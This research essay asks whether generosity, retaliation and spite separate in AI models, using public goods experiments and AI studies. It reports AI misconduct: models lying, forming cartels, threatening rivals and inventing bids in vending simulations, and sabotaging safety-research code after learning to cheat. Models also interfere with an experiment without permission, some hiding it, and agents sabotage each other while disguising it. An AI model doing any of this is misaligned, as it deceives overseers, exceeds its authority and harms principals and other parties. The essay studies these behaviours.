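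Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 to act on the constitution's values, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and allowed it to be suspicious of agents that turn out to be hostile. Suspicion protects Claude without harming anyone, so this isn't permission to retaliate. But the lines on sabotage that *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes from the constitution cover only tasks given by Claude's own principals, meaning Anthropic and the businesses and people Claude works for. Any objection to sabotaging a rival's task would have to come from elsewhere in the constitution. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

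These documents set out what developers want, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The documents also don't show how much of the training involves a provocation.

### Training with rivals

The claim that models rarely meet rivals in training is becoming less true. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that most of the multi-agent training AI companies have disclosed teaches agents to assist another agent. He expects companies to add more complex kinds as they prepare agents for larger tasks. Agents rewarded for their share of the credit may learn to exaggerate their contributions and hide their work from one another, and agents rewarded for beating competitors may learn to exploit or threaten them.

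Anthropic has already trained Claude in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. After this training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machine businesses. Anthropic blamed the training and left it out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared. However, Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model showed none of the earlier deception or power-seeking but still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did.

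This suggests that training can make a model treat rivals worse as well as better. It is weaker evidence that helpfulness and behaviour towards rivals are separate, because Opus 4.8 improved on both, and either one general change in character or two unrelated changes in training could explain that. Also, threatening a competitor to make more money isn't retaliation.

The improvement didn't last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while making a record profit, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

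### Whether traits spread beyond the training situation

The best reply to the argument is that training shapes a general character, not just separate habits. If so, rewarding a model for kindness to users could also make it less likely to retaliate. Anthropic relies on this idea more than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as focused on character and virtue.

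Training a model on one kind of harmful behavior can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

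Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a likely reason. Similar training strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to "toxic" characters. The model seems to have learned about such characters from human writing, and the bad examples made it act more like them. Training it on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is encouraging for training good traits, although restoring a character the developer has already trained may be easier than creating one.

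How far a trait spreads depends on what the training examples suggest about motive. When the users in Betley and colleagues' training data asked for flawed code for a security class, the model wrote the same code but did not become broadly harmful.

This is a problem for the reply, because a generous act fits more than one character. Ada and Ben both share equally, but only Ada rejects low offers. A model trained only on examples of their sharing could turn out like either one. If kind characters in human writing are usually forgiving, the model may learn both traits together. But real people's generosity barely predicts whether they reject low offers, and a devoted assistant could be ruthless towards its user's rivals.

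The reply works better for unprovoked spite. In people, spite seems to go with a lack of concern for others, so a model that learns to care about users may also become less willing to harm strangers for no reason.

An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 provides direct evidence that good behaviour learned in one setting can fail to carry over to another. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks, and it became misaligned in other ways too. For example, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training based on chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

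Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the blackmail seen in tests of earlier Claude models, but also found new failures in other simulations. In one, an AI company was about to run an experiment despite the model's objections. Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5, but no Claude model hid what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In the Claude models, honesty seems to have carried over to this situation better than restraint did. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, so they caution against using these rates to rank models.

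These studies looked for deception, sabotage and hostile statements. They didn't test whether a model would accept a loss to harm someone who had cheated it, so they leave open whether retaliation spreads along with other bad traits.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent could obey its instructions only by keeping the others from obeying theirs. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and observed the agents over four hours.

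All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work while protecting their own, using increasingly aggressive methods and sometimes disguising what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the agents never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them an agent first shut the others out and then let them back in. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

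Pursuit of the assigned goal explains much of the sabotage. Only one version of the program could be in use, so even an agent with no grievance had a reason to stop the others. When a Mythos Preview agent considered shutting the others out, it weighed its worry about harming "real colleagues" against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable. It reasoned about ending the conflict, not about getting even. The sabotage could also benefit the agent that carried it out, as defecting against a defector can, so it wasn't clearly costly punishment.

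The agents probably made the conflict worse by misreading each other's intent. None had set out to obstruct the others, but each saw its work disappear and inferred hostility. Once the sabotage began, they were partly right. Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on those models' repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. Agents that made peace often did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions. But misreading alone doesn't explain the sabotage, because an agent that believes a colleague is obstructing it can still stop and ask a human for help.

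Some of the later sabotage was probably retaliation in the behavioural sense, since agents were harming others who had just harmed them, but there is little evidence that they wanted revenge. A vengeful agent would keep harming its rivals even when this no longer helped with its task. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, agents instead removed their harmful code and apologised. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers gave up their tasks. The agents therefore seem to have been pursuing their goals and to have become more aggressive because they misread one another.

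Lynch and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous incident outside the laboratory. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code for a public software project, the agent published an article attacking him. The researchers believe the agent's purpose was to make him reverse his decision, although the attack looks like revenge.

Anthropic's experiment supports part of the training argument, since Opus 4.8 scored very well on prosocial traits and still sabotaged other agents. But it also suggests that "unshaped" is the wrong word, because training a model to complete its user's task can give it a motive to harm anyone in the way. Agents can also make peace in ways that fail their users, as the losers of the contests did when they abandoned their instructions.

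Behaviour in a conflict can change a great deal from one model to another, as the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models shows. Greater ability doesn't fully explain the change, because Mythos-class models often shut the others out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that prosociality and other capabilities are "orthogonal", meaning that improving one need not improve the other. One scenario can't establish such a general conclusion, because the 120 episodes measure only how often each outcome occurs in this conflict. Copies of a model also tend to act alike, so a single aggressive tendency could appear in all three agents at once.

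### How AI systems could become spiteful

An agent that wants to harm its rival has a reason to keep fighting even when the fight no longer helps it finish its task. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict involving advanced AI, published an analysis of this danger in 2023, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. In it, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". This definition is broader than strict spite because it includes vengefulness as well as hostility towards a particular group or towards everyone, but it excludes punishment meant only to deter.

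They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- **As a commitment.** Rivals may give in to an agent if they believe it will accept heavy losses to hurt them, so training could favour an agent that really wants to.
- **As a shortcut to reward.** If developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in a group, lowering the others' scores helps as much as raising its own.
- **By imitation.** A model that learns from people who retaliate at their own expense may learn to value the harm.
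- **By faulty generalisation.** A model may extend a useful response, such as deterring cheats, to situations where it serves no purpose.

Macé and colleagues consider vengefulness ubiquitous in people and a general wish to harm others rare, so imitating people is more likely to produce vengefulness than unprovoked spite.

They also show how even training with rivals could leave excessive punishment uncorrected. Suppose every agent learns to cooperate until another defects, and then to punish the defector forever. The threat deters every agent from defecting during training, so the punishment is never carried out. The developer never sees that the punishment is too harsh, and training never makes it milder.

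Spite worsens conflict because a spiteful agent minds its own losses less when its rival loses too. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 tokens. If they fight, they destroy 40, and each has an even chance of winning the other 60. Each can therefore expect 30 tokens from a fight. If each agent also dislikes every token its rival gets by *a*, as in the auction model, it will accept a share x only if:

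x − a(100 − x) ≥ 30 − 30a

| Spite (*a*) of both agents | Smallest share each will accept | Shares both will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 1.5 | 54 | None |

With no spite, the agents can badly misjudge each other and still reach a deal. With spite at *a* = 0.5, they have a third as much room for error, and at 1.5 they will fight even if each knows exactly what the other wants. Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop well-behaved AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones.

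The proposed interventions change either what developers reward or the situations they train agents on. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there, and select agents by their own scores instead of their rank. They could also replace zero-sum games, remove vengeful examples from the data, and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in a conflict.

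Macé and colleagues want these changes to work without making AI systems much less competitive. Anthropic's experience suggests this could be hard. Without the training the company dropped, Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier models in the main vending simulation. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports that the model also got worse at handling adversarial situations, probably for the same reason. Macé and colleagues also want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so developers need a way to tell spite from justified punishment.

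The interventions could also backfire by making an AI system easier to exploit. In the example, a selfish rival must offer a spiteful agent with *a* = 0.5 at least 43.3 tokens. If developers remove the spite and the rival knows it, he needs to offer only 30. But if he misjudges the spiteful agent and offers 40, it fights for an expected 30, whereas an agent without spite would accept the 40.

Macé and colleagues think the risk of exploitation is fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful an AI system is or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect the interventions to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended, and in that case it matters less if others exploit the system. Overall, they consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm.

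They are also unsure whether developers could reduce spite in a system whose other goals had gone wrong. If motives that form early in training persist, developers would have to predict which ones become lasting goals. If early motives don't persist, the choice of what to reward would matter more.

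## Whether punishing defectors counts as cooperativeness or as proneness to conflict

Paying to punish a free rider could count as cooperativeness, because it can make a whole group contribute, or as proneness to conflict, because it destroys earnings and may start a feud. Anyone who wants to reduce spite in an AI system has to decide how to classify this behavior.

Suppose two agents, Cora and Dan, each play ten rounds of the public goods game described earlier, in separate groups of four. Both contribute all 20 of their tokens every round. One player in Cora's group contributes nothing, so she spends 5 tokens on punishing him in each of the first two rounds. He then starts contributing everything, and she stops punishing him. In Dan's group, everyone contributes everything and earns 32 tokens a round, but a lottery gives one of the other players 2 extra. Dan spends 1 token every round to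 take 3 from the winner.

Each agent has spent 10 tokens on punishment and taken 30 from other players. They get equal scores on a measure that only adds up punishment. They also get equal scores for generosity because they contributed the same amount.

### Punishment as a contribution

Economists call punishing free riders a second-order public good because the whole group can benefit but only the punisher pays. The table shows what Cora's group earns over ten rounds, assuming that without punishment one member would never contribute and the others always would.

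| Player | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with Cora's punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 440 | 314 |
| Each of the other two contributors | 240 | 304 |
| Cora | 240 | 294 |
| Whole group | 1,160 | 1,216 |

Cora makes the group 56 tokens richer but ends up with 10 fewer than the contributors who left the punishing to her. She still gains 54 tokens because she stays with the same people. Raihani and Bshary point out that punishment is often a volunteer's dilemma, in which a person may profit from volunteering but would rather someone else did it. If the groups changed every round, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, only strangers would benefit from the 10 tokens she spends on punishing.

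The broadest evidence that punishment raises contributions comes from Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people, varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk, and ran each version with and without punishment. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second.

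People also tend to trust those who punish on someone else's behalf. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), online participants could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share with another stranger. Another participant saw whether they had punished and decided how much money to entrust to them. Punishers received 16 percentage points more than non-punishers and returned 8 points more.

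Jordan and colleagues argue that people who gain from being trustworthy, perhaps because they will deal with the same partners again, also gain more from deterring selfishness. Punishing is therefore a smaller net loss for them than for a cheat, which makes it evidence of trustworthiness.

But punishing is weak evidence of trustworthiness when better evidence is available. When the same people could also share money themselves, punishers received only 4 points more than non-punishers who had shared equally often, and were no more trustworthy. People who shared received 37 points more and returned 22 points more than people who didn't. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* also reports a stronger preference for helpful partners than for punitive ones. If we already know how much an agent gives, we probably learn little more about whether to trust it from knowing that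 it punishes on behalf of others.

The remaining argument for the cooperative reading is that others can exploit an agent that never retaliates. In tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did catastrophically in hostile environments. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors, but also exploited cooperators. These results show the value of withdrawing cooperation from a defector, but not that an agent should sacrifice some of its own payoff to harm the defector.

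### Punishment as a source of conflict

Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), tested whether paying to harm a defector is worthwhile when players can also respond by withdrawing cooperation. They had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting gained 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

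Against a partner who always defects, a player loses 2 units a round by cooperating or punishing, and nothing by defecting. Punishment protects the player only if it changes the partner's behaviour, and typically it didn't. In one game, a player punished her partner four times in a row after he defected, but he kept defecting. She finished on −10 and he finished on −9. If she had defected those four times instead and he had made the same choices, she would have finished on −2 and he on 3.

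The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% to 52% of choices in one version and from 43% to 60% in the other, but did not significantly change average earnings. People who punished more earned less. The top earners usually answered defection with defection, and in one version the top five never punished.

We should expect punishers to earn less than the rest of their group, as Cora does, if other people benefit from punishment without paying for it. Their low earnings therefore don't show that punishment is bad for the group. The average earnings are better evidence against punishment, because they didn't rise even though people cooperated more.

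Alsobay and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale. They measured group earnings from 0, if nobody contributes, to 1, if everyone contributes everything. Punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop could be due to chance. The effect varied widely between versions of the game. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk to each other mattered far more than any other feature, and longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk.

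Punishment also provokes retaliation, which many experiments rule out by hiding who punished whom. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players could punish their punishers, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. An early version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports that just over half of those who retaliated against a stranger matched the punishment they had received, while about one in eight exceeded it.

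Counter-punishment could easily cancel out the good Cora does. Suppose the free rider spends as much on punishing her as she spends on punishing him, until he gives in. The group still finishes 16 tokens ahead if he gives in after two rounds, but 36 behind if he holds out for a third.

The same willingness to punish can also lead people to punish cooperators, as it did in some of the 16 cities. In Eriksson and colleagues' Swedish experiment, people who punished more in the ordinary game also tended to punish more in the game with vicarious donors (average correlation 0.30), where most punishment went to people who had helped the group. An agent that punishes free riders is therefore somewhat more likely than others to punish people who don't deserve it.

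### A tool with several uses

Raihani and Bshary think punishment has more than one function. It can deter cheats, but it can also improve the punisher's position relative to the target, whether or not the target's behavior changes. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, Paál and Bereczkei (2015) found that people punished to gain rank, as Dan may be doing, in a public goods game that strongly encouraged rivalry between its 80 participants. How much someone contributed had no significant effect on how much punishment they received, and contributions fell steadily even though players could punish.

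Punishment may not be the reason a free rider reforms. Raihani and Bshary cite two-player experiments in which defectors became more cooperative if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them had no additional effect. Cora contributed 20 tokens in each round as well as punishing, so a free rider who reformed could have been responding partly to her example.

Observers seem to judge punishers on more than the act of punishing. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, people preferred punishers to non-punishers, but thought less of punishers who had declined to look into the matter first. Raihani and Bshary suggest that people often dislike punishers because they suspect punishers of competing.

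Of the three answers, only this one separates Cora from Dan. Counting all punishment as cooperative would give Dan credit for taking money from people who had contributed everything. Counting it all as conflict would rate Cora below a contributor who let the free rider carry on, even though her group would have been 56 tokens poorer if she had done the same. A narrower rule that gives credit only for punishing defectors produces the right result for both agents, but it would give Cora even more credit if the free rider never reformed and she punished him in all ten rounds. That would cost the group 200 tokens, five times as much as Dan destroys.

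### What a score has to record

A score for punishment would be fairer if it described the agent's own behaviour rather than the effect on the group's earnings. Scoring the effect would be simple, but it would reward luck. Cora does well partly because her free rider gives in quickly. Effects are also hard to foresee. When Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics to predict group earnings in new versions of the game with punishment, the academics' average forecast was barely better than guessing the same figure every time.

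| What to record | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Someone who contributed nothing | People who contributed everything |
| Provocation | He profited from the others' contributions | None |
| Proportion | The least that makes free riding unprofitable | Just enough to remove the winner's lead over him |
| Response to amends | Stops | Continues, though nobody has anything to make amends for |
| Punishment that cannot deter | Not yet known | Continues |

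The target matters because punishing a full contributor can't increase his contribution. But the target alone doesn't show whether the punishment is revenge. If the free rider retaliates against Cora, he is harming a contributor, as Dan does, but he is also responding to harm. The record therefore needs to include what the target did, to whom, and who started it. These details also distinguish an agent that punishes only for its own losses from one that punishes for other people's.

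The free rider's gain is a natural benchmark for a proportionate penalty in this game. By contributing nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32, so a penalty above 12 makes free riding a losing choice. Cora spends 5 tokens to remove 15, while spending 4 would have removed exactly 12 and only cancelled the gain. Spending 10 would destroy twice as much as Cora did, although her penalty is already enough to make contributing the better choice. The larger penalty might also work less well, since Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which defectors responded to light punishment but not to harsh punishment.

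An agent that keeps punishing people after they make amends also makes its threat of punishment less effective. Suppose Cora took 15 tokens from the free rider in every round, whatever he did. He would earn 17 tokens by contributing and 29 by not contributing, so he would have an incentive to stop contributing. Her punishment would still look like norm enforcement to anyone who saw only the first two rounds.

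The record should also show whether an agent punishes when it can't deter the target, as in a final round or when the punishment stays hidden. Raihani and Bshary cite several studies in which people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. Cora's free rider reformed in the third round, so her record doesn't show what she would do when punishment can't deter. Another agent with the same record could behave very differently towards someone who never gives in.

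Claessens and colleagues come closest to this kind of record, because they look at the pattern of each person's 12 decisions instead of the total. But each game lasted one round, and participants could only punish by a fixed amount or not at all, so the method can't measure whether someone punishes in proportion to the offence or stops once the other person makes amends.

### Judgements that a score can't settle

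People could agree on every entry in the record and still disagree about whether Cora behaved well. If her game lasted only five rounds, her punishment would leave the group 4 tokens poorer, because the three contributors would gain 62 tokens between them and the free rider would lose 66. Someone who cares only about the total would say she should not have punished him. Someone who thinks he had no right to profit from the others' contributions would probably accept the loss, and might accept a much larger one. People who value retribution for its own sake would also object less to punishment in the final round.

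The answer may be different for an AI agent acting for a principal, because the tokens it spends are not its own. A principal who will deal with the same partners for a long time may want it to punish as Cora did, since her 10 tokens brought back 64. If the agent will never meet the free rider again, punishing him is more like donating the principal's money to strangers, which an agent shouldn't do without permission. The principal could also face retaliation, or blame if the agent mistook an accident for cheating. The agents in Anthropic's experiment made a similar mistake when each assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose.

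A developer could reasonably let an agent stop cooperating with a defector without asking, but require permission before it gives up resources to harm one. This would remove much of the danger of a feud and still give the agent some protection. However, rivals who know the rule would have less to fear, as they would if developers removed spite. How much exploitation a principal should tolerate to spare other people from mistaken punishment is another value judgement, and the principal and those people may well disagree about it.

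## How to test whether generosity and retaliation separate in AI models

The studies of language models described earlier can't show whether a model's generosity predicts its retaliation, because none gave the same models several tests each of giving, retaliation and unprovoked spite. A study that did so could test whether these behaviours come from one disposition, two or three.

### Nine tasks for the same models

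Each row of this table uses the same prices and setting for all three behaviours, so different stakes can't explain a difference between them.

| Setting | Giving | Retaliation | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, cheap | Pay 6 to give a stranger 30 | Pay 6 to remove 30 from a partner who gave nothing after the model gave 50 | Pay 6 to remove 30 from a stranger who has done nothing |
| Points, one for one | Pay 10 to give a stranger 10 | Pay 10 to remove 10 from a player who stole 20 | Pay 10 to remove 10 from a player who stole nothing |
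| Work with tools | Spend leftover computing budget to rescue another agent's failing job | Spend it to delay the job of an agent that deleted the model's files | Spend it to delay the job of an agent that has done nothing |

The retaliation task in the first row comes from Li and Shirado. When the model decides, it has 50 points and its partner has 200, so paying 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's also narrows the gap between them, whereas paying in the second row does not.

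In the third row, the agent has already finished its own work, and any budget it saves counts towards its score. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiment, it therefore can't help its own task by harming the other agent.

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) show how to build scenarios like these in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They tested 19 models in small teams, and 79 of their 240 tasks included shared files and tools. In most tasks, a scripted teammate creates the problem, so every model faces a similar provocation. Most tasks also have a version in which the teammate behaves well, and a similar version could be used to measure spite.

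Wu and colleagues score a model only on tasks it can solve alone. A similar check here would require each model to work out everyone's payoffs, since a model's choice doesn't reveal a disposition if the model has misread what that choice costs.

### Wording and repetition

Rewording a prompt can change how a model responds to a defector without changing how it treats a cooperator. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. When the researchers reworded the instructions, its cooperation rate in one situation, apparently after a partner had defected, fell from at least 86% to 8% or less. Its cooperation rates in the other two situations stayed at 88% or more.

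Every task therefore needs several wordings. Teo described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and Affonso labelled the options with random letters. Researchers should also ask sometimes how many points to remove and sometimes how many to leave, so that a larger number doesn't always mean more harm. Otherwise a model that tends to name large numbers would look both generous and vengeful.

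*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) found that about 20 runs of a game gave a stable score. But repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in a model's answers. A model that always punishes when the prompt mentions a "fee" and never when it mentions a "deduction" would look perfectly reliable on either prompt. Measuring how well a model's scores agree across wordings and across the three tasks would give a better estimate of reliability.

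### What one, two and three factors predict

Suppose the combined scores have reliabilities of 0.8 for giving, 0.7 for retaliation and 0.5 for spite. Spite has the lowest reliability because few models harm anyone unprovoked. By the formula given earlier, even a perfect true correlation would be observed as only 0.75 between giving and retaliation, 0.63 between giving and spite, and 0.59 between retaliation and spite. The numbers in this table are invented, and each cell shows the observed correlation followed by the corrected one.

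| | Giving and retaliation | Giving and spite | Retaliation and spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, from kind to harsh | −0.75 → −1 | −0.63 → −1 | 0.59 → 1 |
| Two factors: giving, and harming | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.59 → 1 |
| Two factors: goodwill, and retaliation | 0 → 0 | −0.63 → −1 | 0 → 0 |
| Three factors | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

If strong reciprocity were right, there would also be a single factor, but giving and retaliation would be positively correlated. The version with goodwill and retaliation as separate factors is closest to the evidence from people, in whom spite seems to be the opposite of altruism while retaliation varies separately.

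Real correlations would fall between these cases. A corrected correlation of −0.5, for example, would mean that two dispositions are related but distinct. Researchers could then compare how well each version predicts a model's choices in tasks left out of the analysis.

### Comparing different models

Models differ in size, data, training methods and developer, so a correlation between two behaviours across models could reflect any of these differences. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. Any other behaviour that changed over the same generations would correlate with cooperation, even if the developers had changed the two for unrelated reasons.

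Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. If giving and retaliation were unrelated, 95% of studies of 40 independent models would find an observed correlation between about −0.31 and 0.31. If those 40 models came from 12 families and each family behaved like a single model, the range would be −0.57 to 0.57, or −0.77 to 0.77 after correction. Researchers should therefore average the models within each family before comparing families, and separately check whether the pattern also appears within families.

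One unusual model can also create much of a correlation. In Wu and colleagues' published data, scores for handling conflict correlate at about −0.36 with the average of the other seven teamwork skills. Removing Nemotron 3 Ultra weakens the correlation to about −0.16. Models can also raise their conflict score by holding firm in a negotiation, which isn't retaliation.

### Personas and checkpoints

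Researchers could tell a model to play a generous character, tell it to play a selfish one, or give it no persona, and compare how much it retaliates. Because the model is the same each time, differences in training can't explain the result. But the result may only show what the model associates with the word "generous". The instruction should mention only giving, because a word like "kind" could also cover forgiveness.

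Researchers should check that the persona changes giving. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model gave away 46.4% of its money with no persona, 49.1% as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. The generous persona would be almost useless for testing retaliation, because the model had little room to become more generous.

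A dictator game would be better for this check than an ultimatum game, where a greedy proposer may offer half to avoid rejection. According to a later revision of *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Claude Opus 4.8 still offered an equal split in the ultimatum game when instructed to be greedy if the responder was fair or greedy, but kept about 90% if the responder was selfless.

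Comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, can show whether training changes one disposition but not the other. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven model families in *Coopshift*. The first had been trained only to predict text, the second had also been trained on example answers, and the third had been trained further using preferences or rewards.

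In single public goods decisions, the third checkpoint cooperated an average of 8.6 percentage points more often than the second. When copies of the same checkpoint played 200 rounds together and could see the last 40, the third cooperated 0.8 points less often than the second. The last stage of training may therefore have increased cooperation with strangers without making it last, but the results varied widely between model families. The games let players withdraw cooperation but not pay to punish others.

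Liu and colleagues also gave different checkpoints the same invented history and recorded their next choice. This method would suit tests of retaliation because every checkpoint would respond to the same provocation. However, the earliest checkpoints may often give unusable answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of flattery by language models, 15–48% of answers from models trained only to predict text were usable, compared with over 90% for most later checkpoints.

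If giving rose between two checkpoints and retaliation stayed the same, that stage of training would have separated the two dispositions. But developers change many things in each stage, so the comparison wouldn't show which training examples were responsible.

### Training only generosity

The strongest test would be to train copies of one open model, changing only what the examples teach. One group of copies would learn from examples of giving to people who had neither helped nor harmed the giver, a second from examples of forgiving, and a third from unrelated text of the same length. All the copies would then do the nine tasks, none of which would resemble the training examples.

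Some of the examples should show gifts to richer people or gifts of more than half. If every example ended in an equal split, the model could learn to prefer equality, which would also give it a reason to reject low offers.

A preference for equality could explain the result of the closest existing experiment. Zhang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity inside the Llama model that distinguished its generous persona from its selfish one, then strengthened that pattern without using a persona. The model's average investment in a trust game rose from 16.4% to 43.2% of its money. It also demanded higher offers as the responder in an ultimatum game.

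A change to the model that the researchers found using a giving task also made it readier to reject offers, which counts against separation. But the change may have made the model prefer equal splits, or just name larger amounts of money. It had little effect on the model's answers to three number puzzles, but those have definite right answers, so they are a weak test of whether the model was just naming larger amounts. The experiment also had no task in which the model could pay to punish.

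### Games and team performance

Games are useful to developers only if behaviour in them predicts what agents do elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 41 open models from 12 families. Each model first played six games. Copies of it then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. A language model graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

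In one game, players drew on a common pool to improve their own group's output. For each standard deviation more that a model drew, its reports scored lower on all three measures, by 0.02 for accuracy, 0.16 for quality and 0.23 for completeness. The other games gave mixed results. Models that contributed more to their group in a public goods game wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete.

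In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, a player could spend a token to take two from a group member who had taken too much from a shared resource. The researchers scored how much each model took from the resource but not how much it punished, so the study can't show whether punitive models make better or worse teammates.

The links between games and reports are also less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but game scores differ only between the 41 models. The published equation for the reports adjusts for each model's size, benchmark scores and use of reasoning, but it has no separate intercept for each model or family to account for other differences. It therefore probably treats related results as independent, which makes the estimates look too precise.

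In the proposed study, researchers could check whether retaliation in the points games predicts retaliation in the work scenarios. If it didn't, the games would be a poor guide to how agents treat one another at work, no matter how many factors fit the game data.

### Refusals, suspicion and models that never punish

Suppose a model refuses to answer in 60 of 100 retaliation trials, punishes in 10 and chooses not to punish in 30. Its punishment rate is 10% if researchers count refusals as decisions not to punish, and 25% if they leave refusals out. In a giving task, counting refusals as giving nothing would make the same model look stingy. A few models that often refuse would then score low on both giving and retaliation, which could create a spurious positive correlation between the two. Researchers should report refusals as a separate outcome.

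A scoring method can also assume in advance whether generosity and retaliation separate. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) used acceptance of ultimatum offers to measure altruism. By that measure, Ben is more altruistic than Ada because he accepts more offers, although they share equally.

Tests should score a model's choices, not its explanations of them. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) strengthened an internal pattern linked to forgiveness in a small Qwen model. In a costly punishment game, the model's answers then sounded more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving.

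A model may behave better than usual in every task if it detects signs of a test, which would make generosity and forgiveness look more closely linked than they are. Scenarios that resemble ordinary work reduce this risk. Researchers could also check whether models that mention a test in their reasoning choose differently from those that don't.

If a model never punishes, training it to be more generous can't reduce its retaliation, so generosity and retaliation would appear separate even if they weren't. Before the training experiment, researchers should lower the price of punishment and increase the provocation until the model retaliates about half the time. If it won't harm anyone even when doing so is free, they need a different model.

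### Results that would refute separation

A correlation across models probably couldn't show by itself that generosity and retaliation aren't separate. With 12 independent model families, even a corrected correlation of −0.7 between giving and retaliation would have a 95% range from −1 to about 0.1.

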